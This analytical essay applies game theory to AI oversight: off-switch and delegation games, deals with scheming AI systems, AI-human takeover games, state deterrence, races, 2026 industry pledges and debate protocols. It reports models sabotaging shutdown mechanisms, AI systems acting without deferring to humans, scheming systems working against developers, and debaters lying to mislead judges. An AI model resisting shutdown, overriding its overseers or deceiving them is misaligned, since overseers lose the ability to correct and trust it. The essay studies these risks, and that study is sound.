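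In their first theorem, the AI player switches from asking to playing in one situation while the human's policy stays the same. If the switch doesn't make the AI player worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either. The theorem needs two conditions on the payoffs. The first is that there is a single function $\Phi$ that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever only that player changes its policy. (A game that meets this condition is a Markov potential game.) The human's payoff is then the sum of $\Phi$ and a remainder $W$ that depends only on the AI player's policy. The second condition is that $W$ doesn't fall when the AI player asks less. The change in the human's payoff is

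$$\Delta V_H=\Delta\Phi+\Delta W.$$

The first term is the AI player's own gain, and the second is at least 0 by assumption, so the sum can't be negative.

This theorem depends only on the payoffs and assumes nothing about anyone's rationality or beliefs, so it applies at every decision point, including those that play never reaches. In Overman and Bayati's main case, the two players have identical payoffs, so whatever helps one helps the other. The guarantee weakens quickly when payoffs differ. If each player's reward may differ from a shared reward by up to $\kappa$ per step, the human can lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. At $\gamma=0.99$, the loss can reach $400\kappa$.

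Their second theorem assumes that the players have identical payoffs and that some pair of policies avoids every unsafe action. Among such pairs, the one with the lowest oversight costs is an equilibrium, because neither player can lower the costs alone without making an unsafe action possible.

It may not be the only stable pair, though. In one of Overman and Bayati's experiments, an unsafe action costs 50, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. At a single step where the proposed action is unsafe, both players therefore get:

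| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI player plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI player asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Playing and trusting is also an equilibrium if each player expects the other not to cooperate, because asking or overseeing alone lowers the payoff by 0.1 and prevents nothing. The players can be rational, want the same thing and know this about each other, and still let the unsafe action happen. To avoid it, each has to think the other might cooperate, but a small chance is enough. The AI player should ask if it thinks the chance that the human is overseeing is above 0.2%. In general, this threshold is the payoff lost by asking divided by the harm.

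The players learned to cooperate in both experiments. The first used a grid world in which the system's usual route ran through lava. The AI player and the human player, both trained programs, learned to intervene at about 28% of steps and avoided the lava completely. The second used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. Copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters played both roles. Because the two players trained together and could adapt to each other, the experiments don't show how well the AI player would coordinate with a real person.

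The second theorem requires safe behaviour only in situations that the two policies can reach from the start. If the AI player plays where it should have asked, and this leads to a situation that neither policy was meant to reach, the theorem doesn't cover what either player would do there.

### Repeated deferral

The same problem arises in a repeated off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for future work. Suppose a human uses one AI system for many actions, each worth +10 or −10 with the same odds as before, and can retire the system between rounds. She is rational, and the system is assumed to know this and to share her goals, so it should defer in every round. Backward induction rules out cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't rule out deference here, because deferring is best in the last round too. Now suppose the system acts without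 asking in the third round. It is then unclear what the human should expect in the fourth.

Like early misbehaviour, the refusal shows that some premise of the one-round theorem is false, but not which one. Which premise is false matters in the repeated game, because the human has to decide whether to keep using the system. It doesn't matter in the one-round game, because she has no decisions left once the system has acted.

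The usual equilibrium concepts don't fully determine a player's beliefs. In Benavoli and colleagues' signalling game, for example, the system must update its beliefs by Bayes' rule after any message that some type of human would send. After any other message, it must still hold some belief, but the definition doesn't specify which.

The human has at least four explanations to consider:

| Explanation of the refusal | What the system will do next | A sensible response |
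|---|---|---|
| It made a slip | Defer | Carry on, but watch for more slips |
| It thinks she errs more than 40% of the time | Act without asking again | Show it that she is more reliable |
| It had information that made it almost sure of this action | Defer when it is less sure | Find out what it knew |
| It has different goals | Act whenever that serves them | Retire it |

The belief revision rules discussed earlier lead to different choices among these. A human who attributes surprises to slips chooses the first, while one who looks for a rational explanation chooses the second or third. None of the rules leads to the fourth, because they all take the payoffs as known.

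If she allows for some doubt about the system from the start, she can use Bayes' rule, but the answer depends heavily on how much doubt she has. Suppose a system that works as intended acts without asking in 1% of rounds. There is a 5% chance that the system distrusts her judgement and always acts, which is worth 2 a round to her. It may instead have different goals and always act on them, which is worth −10 a round to her. If she initially puts the chance of different goals at 5%, seeing the system act without asking once raises it to 46%. The next round is then worth about −3.2 to her, and she should retire the system. If she initially puts the chance at 1%, the next round is worth about 0.8, and she should keep the system. The initial chance above which she should retire it is about 1.6%. The one-round theorem can't help her choose the initial chance, because it assumes that the chance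 is 0.

There is some evidence that it shouldn't be 0 for current AI systems. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who warned language models that starting the next task would trigger their shutdown. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is meant to take priority over other instructions. Nobody designed these models to be the uncertain assistant of the off-switch game, so their behaviour doesn't test the theorem, but it suggests that a human who sees a refusal shouldn't assume the system was working as intended.

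Repetition also makes the system's beliefs about the human harder to specify. Suppose the system expects her to err 10% of the time. She might have an independent 10% chance of making a mistake in each round. Or, as in Wängberg and colleagues' model, there might be a 10% chance that she wants the opposite of what is good for her, which would make her wrong in every round. In the first round, deferring is worth 5 under either assumption. Now suppose she blocks an action that the system later discovers would have been good. Deferring is still worth 5 if her errors are independent. But if she is either always right or always wrong, the system concludes that she is always wrong, so deferring is worth −4 and the system stops doing it after one mistake.

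Under the assumption that the human is either always right or always wrong, she can lose the system's trust without making a mistake. If the system never finds out what the actions were worth, five refusals in a row from the start would convince it that she is too likely to be wrong. A human who is always right has about a 1% chance of having to refuse the first five proposals. If she foresees this and many rounds remain, it may be worth approving a bad fifth action, because she would lose 4 points in every later round without the system's deference. Her best answer then depends on how the system will interpret it, so she needs beliefs about the system that she didn't need in the one-round game.

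## Promises, threats and rules in AI development

A company may promise to pay an AI system for its cooperation, or to pause development if its safeguards prove inadequate. A state may threaten to sabotage a rival's project, and a regulator may threaten to fine firms that break a rule. In each case, the speaker announces a choice it will make later. The announcement influences a rational listener only if the listener expects the speaker to want to make that choice when the time comes.

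### Deals with AI systems

Suppose a company suspects that an AI system is secretly working against it, and offers to pay the system for a confession. The system must confess before it is paid, and by then the company has what it wanted and would only lose money by paying. A company that cares only about the confession and the money won't pay, so a rational system that knows this stays silent.

A series of deals doesn't make the company's promises credible if both sides know which deal is the last. The company would break its promise in that deal, and by backward induction its earlier promises are not credible either. The same reasoning rules out cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each step back requires one more level of knowledge about the other side's rationality.

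The most detailed model of such bargains is in a law review article, Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). It treats humans and AI systems as two players who choose simultaneously whether to attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better for each player whatever the other does, so rational players attack even if they know nothing about each other.

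Humans could promise not to shut AI systems down arbitrarily, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that the systems would believe the promise. Humans would give something up by keeping it, and they could withdraw it later. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein model the problem as a repeated game whose last round has the original payoffs. Both players attack in that round, and a system that foresees this does better by attacking first.

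One proposal is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Without contracts, a trade is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if neither does, but a side that takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If courts make a side that breaks the deal compensate the other, each gets 2 when only one keeps it. Keeping the deal is then better whatever the other side does, so neither has to know that the other is rational, though both have to expect the court to enforce the contract.

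No court can enforce a contract not to attack, since the attack might destroy the court. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade would prevent an attack anyway. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 that one side would get by attacking alone.

Whether this survives a known last round depends on an easily missed assumption. One of their footnotes says that cooperation emerges only if the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance. But their appendix solves a game of exactly three rounds by backward induction, and the players cooperate. There, a round of cooperation is worth 4 to each player, a lone attack 10 and a mutual attack 2. An attack also replaces everything the attacker has earned so far:

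| After two rounds of cooperation | Attacker loses earlier gains | Attacker keeps earlier gains |
|---|---|---|
| Total from cooperating again | 12 | 12 |
| Total from attacking alone | 10 | 18 |
| Result of backward induction | Cooperation is possible | Both attack in the first round |

An attacker might well lose its savings in a war, but an AI system that has used the computing power it bought keeps the results, and people who have received a vaccine stay vaccinated. To that extent, the second column is more realistic, and the footnote is a better guide than the appendix.

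Even in the first column, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because nobody wants to be the only one to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation is risk-dominant, which roughly means that it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other equally likely to cooperate or attack. With the appendix's numbers, such a player expects 6 from either choice. In the larger model, if lasting cooperation is worth $X$ in total, a player should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above

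$$\frac{1000}{X-4000}.$$

At 1,667 trades, where cooperation first beats attacking, this chance is 99.9%. It falls to 50% at 2,000 trades and to 10% at about 4,700. Knowing that the other player is rational isn't enough for a player to decide whether to cooperate, since a rational player attacks if it expects an attack.

Salib and Goldstein recognise that doubts about rationality make cooperation harder, and they see legal rights as a partial remedy. If humans granted rights early, while AI systems were still weak and humans could exploit them, they would be giving something up, which would show that they understand the payoffs and mean to cooperate.

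### Unknown end dates, reputation and outside enforcement

People usually don't know which deal will be their last. Suppose an attacker keeps its earlier gains, and each trade has the same chance $h$ of being the last. The expected value of future trade is then $3/h$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $h$ is below 0.06%. An AI system that made one trade a day would have to expect to keep trading for more than four and a half years. Companies replace their models much faster than that, although a system might care about what its successors can earn.

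Not knowing the end date also doesn't help if everyone knows a latest possible date, because the argument can start from there. Salib and Goldstein's proposal works only while human labour is worth something to AI systems. They think it could keep some value long after AI systems surpass people at every task. But if both sides knew a year by which that value would certainly be gone, that year would serve as a last round.

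Reputation may do more to make a developer's promises credible. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025, proposes paying AI systems that conspire against their developers but have at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. In return, a system might demonstrate its misalignment, point out security holes or stop sabotaging safety research. A company would deal with a succession of such systems, so it has a reason to honour early deals, just as the chain store has a reason to fight early entrants. Redwood Research recommends building a track record now, with deals that pay out immediately.

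These deals can work even if the system is far from certain that it will be paid. Suppose payment is worth 5% as much to the system as control over the future, and confessing means giving up a 1% chance of that control. The system should confess if it thinks the chance of being paid is above 20%. Backward induction rules out the deal only because it sets that chance to 0, so the deal can become possible if the system has a small doubt that the company is a pure optimiser. However, Redwood Research warns that implausibly generous offers might reduce trust.

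However, there may be few future deals. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later post that builds on this work, argues that if AI progress is very fast, there might be little time between systems so weak that companies can control them without deals and systems so strong that no affordable deal would satisfy them. A company that expected this would have little reason to protect its reputation.

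Outside enforcement gives the last move to a third party. AI systems can't sue, so Redwood Research suggests that companies pay into a foundation whose trustees represent the systems' interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could show whether a system had kept its side of the deal. The company couldn't take the money back once the system had confessed. The system would no longer have to trust the company to keep its promise later, but it would have to trust the trustees and the courts, whose incentives may be better.

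It also has to believe that the foundation exists. When a company announces something in public, the people who hear it gain common knowledge of the announcement. An AI system may not, because its developer controls much of what it sees and remembers, a problem discussed in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. If the system can't distinguish a real offer from a test, both possibilities are in the same cell of its partition, however sincere the offer is.

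The taxonomy favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon. Evidence of misalignment is a good thing to ask for in such a deal because a company can verify much of it at once, while a promise never to attempt a takeover can't be checked for years. The AI system only has to behave better when humans offer a deal and respond to whether they seem likely to keep it; it doesn't have to be a consistent optimiser. A company can test whether a system behaves this way, but it can't test for common knowledge of rationality.

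### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence between states called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. According to the paper, a state that sees a rival building vastly more powerful AI faces a threat to its survival whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. States will therefore disable such projects, and a state that expects this has less reason to start one.

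This can be modelled as a game with three moves. State A first decides whether to start a project. If it does, state B either sabotages the project or lets it continue. If B sabotages it, A either retaliates or accepts the loss. A is deterred if it knows that B would sabotage the project, and B's choice depends on whether it expects retaliation.

If A has started its project, deterrence has failed, but sabotage can still be rational because it can prevent the outcome B fears. Nuclear retaliation saves nobody once the missiles have landed, so B's threat is more credible than a nuclear one, as long as B acts before the project succeeds. A's threat to retaliate is weaker than B's, since retaliation doesn't restore the project. Backward induction supports MAIM if A would not retaliate, B knows this, and A knows that B knows it.

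The trouble is that B has to decide at a decision point that it didn't expect to reach. Suppose B gives A's project a 30% chance of success, which would cost B 100, and thinks sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping it. Sabotage then saves B an expected 15. Retaliation would cost B 60, and before the project started B thought it only 10% likely. Whether B still wants to carry out its threat depends on how it explains A's decision:

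| What B concludes when A starts | Expected loss avoided by sabotage | Expected cost of retaliation | B's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 15 | 6 | Sabotage |
| A is reckless, and 40% likely to retaliate | 15 | 24 | Hold back |
| A is equally reckless, but its project is also twice as likely to succeed | 30 | 24 | Sabotage |
| Only missiles could stop the project, which makes retaliation 80% likely | 15 | 48 | Hold back |

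In the second row, A has just ignored one danger, and B reasonably fears that it will ignore the next. A state that foresees this might start its project in order to look reckless. B's threat is credible because of the belief that A responds sensibly to incentives, and A's first move calls that belief into question.

The last row corresponds to an objection in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. It also objects that such deterrence threatens military escalation even before then.

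Knowledge of each other's rationality is therefore only one of the premises. A also has to believe that B can see the project, that B finds it threatening and that B's weapons would work. States have good reason to conceal whether these are true, and a state that starts a project because it misjudges one of them may still be rational.

### Safety rules that backfire

States that deter each other have no authority above them to enforce rules, but companies within a state usually face a regulator. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator and two firms. The regulator first sets minimum safety standards. One firm, the generalist, then chooses how safe and how capable to make a general-purpose AI system. The other, the specialist, adapts the system for a particular use and sells it. The firms bargain in advance over how to share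 the revenue.

They first show that a weak safety standard that applies only to specialists can make the final product less safe. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen, leaving out capability and bargaining. Each firm earns 4 for every unit of safety in the final product, because customers pay for safety. Adding $x$ units costs a firm $x^2$.

| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Payoffs (generalist, specialist) |
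|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | (12, 12) |
| The final product must reach 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | (14, 1.75) |
| The generalist must add 3 and the final product must reach 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | (15, 15) |

The rule in the second row is harmful even though it demands less than the firms would do anyway, because it forces the specialist to make up whatever the generalist leaves out. The generalist can work this out by backward induction, so it adds nothing and leaves all the work to the specialist.

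The third row illustrates the other main result of Laufer and colleagues, that stronger standards for both firms can benefit everyone subject to them. Both firms would prefer that each add 3, but neither can rely on the other to do so without a rule. Without one, the specialist would add only 2 however much the generalist had added, but the standard makes its promise to add 3 credible.

These arguments rely on forward knowledge of rationality, which means the generalist must know that the specialist will choose rationally. The specialist doesn't need to explain why the generalist built the system as it did, because it can see the system it receives. If the system were unexpectedly unsafe, that would change how much work the specialist has to do, but its reasoning would still hold.

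This changes if firms doubt that the regulator will enforce the rule. The model assumes strict penalties, but in practice the regulator must decide at the end whether to punish a firm whose product people may already depend on. Suppose the regulator checks the generalist's work before release, but can act against the specialist only afterwards, with a fine of 5. In the third row, the specialist would save 1 by adding 2 instead of 3, so it complies only if it thinks the chance of a fine is at least 20%.

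If the specialist puts that chance at 10%, the generalist can still get it to comply by adding about 3.3 units, which leaves less for the specialist to do. But if the generalist adds only 3 because it wrongly believes the specialist fears a fine, it ends up with 11, less than it would have earned without any rule. So the generalist's best choice depends on what the specialist believes about the regulator, even if the generalist knows exactly what the regulator will do.

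The weak rule still reduces safety when the firms have some doubt about enforcement. At the same 10%, the generalist adds about 0.8 units, just enough to keep the specialist compliant, and the final product's safety still reaches only 3.5. Safety returns to 4 only when the firms expect almost no enforcement. A regulator that deals with many firms can reduce such doubts by fining early offenders, even when a fine alone isn't worth the trouble.

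### Races

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013. Several teams each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1, without seeing the others' choices. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI system doesn't cause a disaster. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the others get $1-e$, where $e$ measures the teams' enmity.

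Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one leads by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the rival can win by choosing a little less than $s-\Delta$. This is better for the rival than losing if $s-\Delta>(1-e)s$, so the leader is secure only as long as

$$s\le \Delta/e.$$

With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 20%, or 40% if enmity is half as great. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity increase the danger, and that better information about capabilities can too.

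Off-path decision points aren't a problem here because each team chooses only once. Its whole plan is a single number, and it never has to form new beliefs after a surprising move. But each team still has to predict the other's choice. A leader can choose a safety level of almost 0.7 and still win if its rival chooses 0.5, but only 0.2 if the rival chooses zero. The rival's choice depends in turn on what it expects the leader to do, and the model doesn't explain how the two teams come to predict each other correctly.

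Some races don't need such predictions. In Salib and Goldstein's first game, attacking is best whatever the other player does, so rationality is enough to produce the bad outcome. The calls of 2026 for AI companies to slow down together make sense only if the companies are in a different kind of game, where each would slow down if it expected the others to. For two companies, the payoffs to each might be:

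| | Rival slows down | Rival goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company goes on | 3 | 2 |

A company should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Even if both companies prefer to slow down together and both know this, they may still go on because each suspects that the other isn't confident enough to slow down. If going on alone were worth 5 instead of 3, no amount of confidence would lead either company to slow down.

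Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down on 12 September 2026. In early November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* presents the two as in tension, but even a company that would rather slow down does best in the table by continuing while its rivals continue. The finding also compares two years, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic did after 12 September. But it doesn't give rivals much reason to raise their estimate above two thirds.

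Anthropic also withheld the details of what was driving the acceleration. According to Boston 25 News, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing them might give others a road map for going faster. Companies that want to convince each other they are slowing down will often face this problem, because the most convincing evidence may also be the most useful to a competitor.

Real races last for years, and companies see each other's products along the way. A simultaneous-move model fairly describes a single research decision that nobody else can observe. Once companies announce what they will do later, and rivals watch whether they do it, the model must again include off-path decision points.

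### Announced moves in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that it had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Keeping the old pledge might have meant losing its position without reducing the danger from other developers. A rational competitor that knew this could have doubted the pledge all along. The new policy is easier to believe because it promises a pause only when pausing would put Anthropic at relatively little disadvantage, but for the same reason it does less to reassure anyone in a close race. Because Anthropic changed the policy before the pledge was tested, nobody learned whether it would have paused.

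The September pledges are easier to check. Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for the work.

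Later in October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also gave up its right to block METR's publications. It can still ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. This works like the escrow account. Anthropic might well want to suppress an unfavourable finding once it exists, so it gave METR the decision to publish in advance.

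OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, TheZvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators get access to model checkpoints, source code and training data for agreed purposes. But the engagements are short (six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo), and the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

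OpenAI also keeps more of the later moves. Apollo may publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which limits the harm from this restriction. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired regard the arrangement as a retreat from the pledge. They are well informed but hardly neutral. OpenAI describes these agreements as only a first phase.

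The two companies made similar pledges, neither with a deadline or a penalty. After about two months, the companies had kept their pledges to very different degrees. Anyone who had considered both pledges equally reliable because both companies were rational and had said the same thing would have been wrong about at least one.

OpenAI says that the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September. The one-page accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external evaluator and a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It is not a law, and it doesn't name a common evaluator or a testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). Avani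 Desai runs a company that sells external evaluations. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), her Fortune article about who audits the auditors, she sees a "giant loophole" in the deal.

In the regulation game, the accord would be a rule with no regulator to enforce it. If a company does better by breaking it whatever the others do, a rational company breaks it, and rational competitors expect this. The accord can still make a difference if each company prefers to comply as long as the others do. Because the six signed the same page in public, they have common knowledge of the text, but not of one another's intentions, and the accord's vagueness makes it hard to tell compliance from evasion. A vague common standard can also displace a stricter promise. TheZvi suspects this happened when OpenAI cited the accord and left out Altman's pledge.

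The companies may also comply because they expect binding rules if they don't. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as part of a light regulatory approach that the president called "self-policing". On 4 October he announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If the companies think the government would respond to a breach with regulation, the government in effect enforces the accord. But it has so far said that it prefers self-policing, so the companies would have to believe that a breach would change its mind.

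## Guarantees that need only one rational player

A company that signs a voluntary accord has to guess whether its rivals will comply and what the government will do if they don't. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player can protect itself without guessing what the other will do.

### A floor that holds against any opponent

Suppose a developer tests its network by having an AI system attack it. The developer first chooses a defence. The system sees the defence and attacks fast or slowly. The developer then sees the attack and either patches the network or disconnects it. The table gives the developer's score, and the system's score is the same number with the opposite sign.

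| Defence | Attack | Developer patches | Developer disconnects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Fast | 3 | 1 |
| Sandbox | Slow | 0 | 2 |
| Firewall | Fast | 6 | 0 |
| Firewall | Slow | −1 | 1 |

By backward induction, the developer patches after a fast attack and disconnects after a slow one. The system therefore attacks slowly, which leaves the developer with a payoff of 2 behind the sandbox and 1 behind the firewall. The developer chooses the sandbox, and the value of the game is 2.

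The method is the same as in the delegation game, but here the developer's plan guarantees a score of 2 or 3 whatever the system does, even if it is irrational. The system can also hold the developer to at most 2 by always attacking slowly.

The proof for longer games gives every decision point its backward-induction value. A player that follows the plan does not change this value with its own moves. The opponent's best move leaves it unchanged, and no other move can lower it, so the player ends with at least the value it started with. Apt and Simon call a plan with the highest possible worst-case payoff a security strategy. They state the minimax theorem, by which every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game consists of such strategies.

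The same proof works from any decision point, so it holds even after an unexpected move. If the developer chooses the firewall, the system doesn't need to know whether this was a slip, a bluff or a sign of irrationality, because a slow attack still holds the developer to at most 1.

However, securing the guarantee can mean accepting a lower expected score. If the developer thinks a fast attack is more than 25% likely whichever defence it uses, the firewall has the higher expected score. A developer that maximises expected score would then choose the firewall and might get only 1. To be sure of getting 2, the developer has to ignore its beliefs about the system.

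Players can work out a floor in other games too, by assuming that the opponent wants to minimize their payoff. In the delegation game, the developer's floor is 1, which it gets by stopping at once. Settling for the floor in a zero-sum game loses nothing against a competent opponent, who wouldn't let the player have more, but in the delegation game the developer gives up any chance of getting 3 or 5.

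### Solving chess in two rounds

Some zero-sum games also require very little reasoning about the other player. Ewerhart (2000), in *Chess-like games are dominance solvable in at most two steps*, studied finite zero-sum games of perfect information with three possible results, such as a win, a draw and a loss. After two rounds of deleting both players' weakly dominated strategies, every remaining pair of strategies leads to the same result, however many moves the game has.

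If one player can force a win, a single round is enough, because a strategy that always wins weakly dominates any that sometimes doesn't. If neither can, two rounds remove every strategy that could still lose, so only draws remain. The first round requires players to be cautious, and the second requires each to expect the other to have completed the first. (Nobody could actually do this for chess, which has far too many strategies to list.)

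In the delegation game, the same procedure takes four rounds, one for each decision point. Each additional move adds a round, and *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (2023) gives an infinite centipede game that requires infinitely many rounds.

Opposed interests are only part of the explanation, because the number of possible outcomes also matters. Ewerhart later proved that a zero-sum game with $n$ possible outcomes takes at most $n-1$ rounds. Chess has three outcomes, so it needs at most two rounds however long it lasts. The delegation game isn't zero-sum, but it also takes $n-1$ rounds, since it has five outcomes and takes four. A long zero-sum game with many different scores might need many rounds, but a player could still secure the game's value without going through them.

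### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game for supervising AI systems whose answers people can't check. Two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides who wins. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point that the debaters end on, rather than compare everything about the two places.

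Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a fast algorithm to study the game mathematically. Optimal play can then answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps only after a very long time. One such problem is counting the primes below a huge number. Alice states the total and how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob picks that half, Alice divides it again, and they continue until the judge has only one number to check.

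In this game, the honest debater wins by playing optimally, whatever the other does. If Alice gives only true counts, Bob can't find a false one, and if she lies, he can win by always picking the half with the false count. If both play optimally, Alice tells the truth from the start, because she would lose by lying. Developers therefore need to run debates only during training and can afterwards just ask for the answer. But if only the dishonest debater plays optimally, the honest one isn't guaranteed to win. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute, so they suggest training two copies of the same system against each other.

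If neither debater plays optimally, small errors can add up. A debate over about a billion numbers takes 30 rounds to narrow to a single one. If Alice hides one false count in each round and Bob finds it 95% of the time, he exposes her in only 21% of debates. Irving and colleagues leave open whether debaters that play almost optimally would be almost honest.

Training might not produce good play. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to expose lies, and then lying becomes advantageous again. Some learning methods for zero-sum games don't require either player to model the other's reasoning. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) uses one in which each player minimises its regret, which is how much better the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have done. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026)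 argues that research on oversight should focus on what debaters can learn, since a good strategy is of little use if training can't find it.

The guarantee also depends on the judge. In Irving and colleagues' one experiment, an honest program and a lying one took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. The liar won the other 11%, although both programs searched thousands of continuations before each move. Good play guarantees a player the value of the game, but that value may favour the liar if the judge is easy to mislead. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), only the human judges corrected themselves.

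### When the honest debater can't find the lie

Even two equally strong debaters may be unable to find a flaw they both know is there. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and says that no interval contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, so Bob can only guess which interval to challenge. The result about PSPACE avoids this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives an honest debater with limited computing power a strategy that works against any opponent, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument.

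*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she thinks he got wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. A human judges the last claim. Alice scores only if she gets the direction of Bob's error right, so she gains little from a flaw that she can't locate either.

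The protection is stronger for an honest prover than for an honest estimator. Leaving out the exact bounds, the two guarantees are:

- There is an honest prover that wins against every estimator.
- For every dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps it from profiting.

The prover has a minimax guarantee, provided that a suitable argument exists and the prover can find it. The estimator's best strategy may depend on the prover it faces, and the proof constructs that strategy from the prover's. The relevant concept is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other replies to it. An estimator that adapted to one prover during training therefore has no guarantee against a different one. The protection also holds only on average over many questions.

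If both play well, the prover answers nearly every question correctly, but the theorem sets a strict standard for playing well. The standard depends on a number $\rho$, which measures how easily errors in the smaller claims can overturn the main one. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so $\rho=4$. (The July 2026 revision corrects a mistake in how the original paper defined this condition.) With $\rho=4$ and five levels of claims, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy only if both players are within about 0.0000024 of their best payoffs, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it guarantees nothing for debaters that fall short of this.

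*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives rules that protect both sides without requiring either to know the other's strategy. Alice says which of her smaller claims are true. If her argument is too sensitive to errors, Bob points this out and wins. Otherwise, he picks a claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument. With $\rho=4$, he has at least a 25% chance of picking a false claim at each level if Alice is lying. Over five levels, he catches her in at least 1 in 1,024 debates.

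An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject Alice's answer. About 4,700 debates would catch a liar with 99% probability, whereas checking everything would mean judging 9.5 billion claims if every claim had 99 parts. Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters, but for Bob it is closer to a security strategy, because he would do better to go straight to the lie if he knew where it was.

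### Debaters whose interests are not opposed

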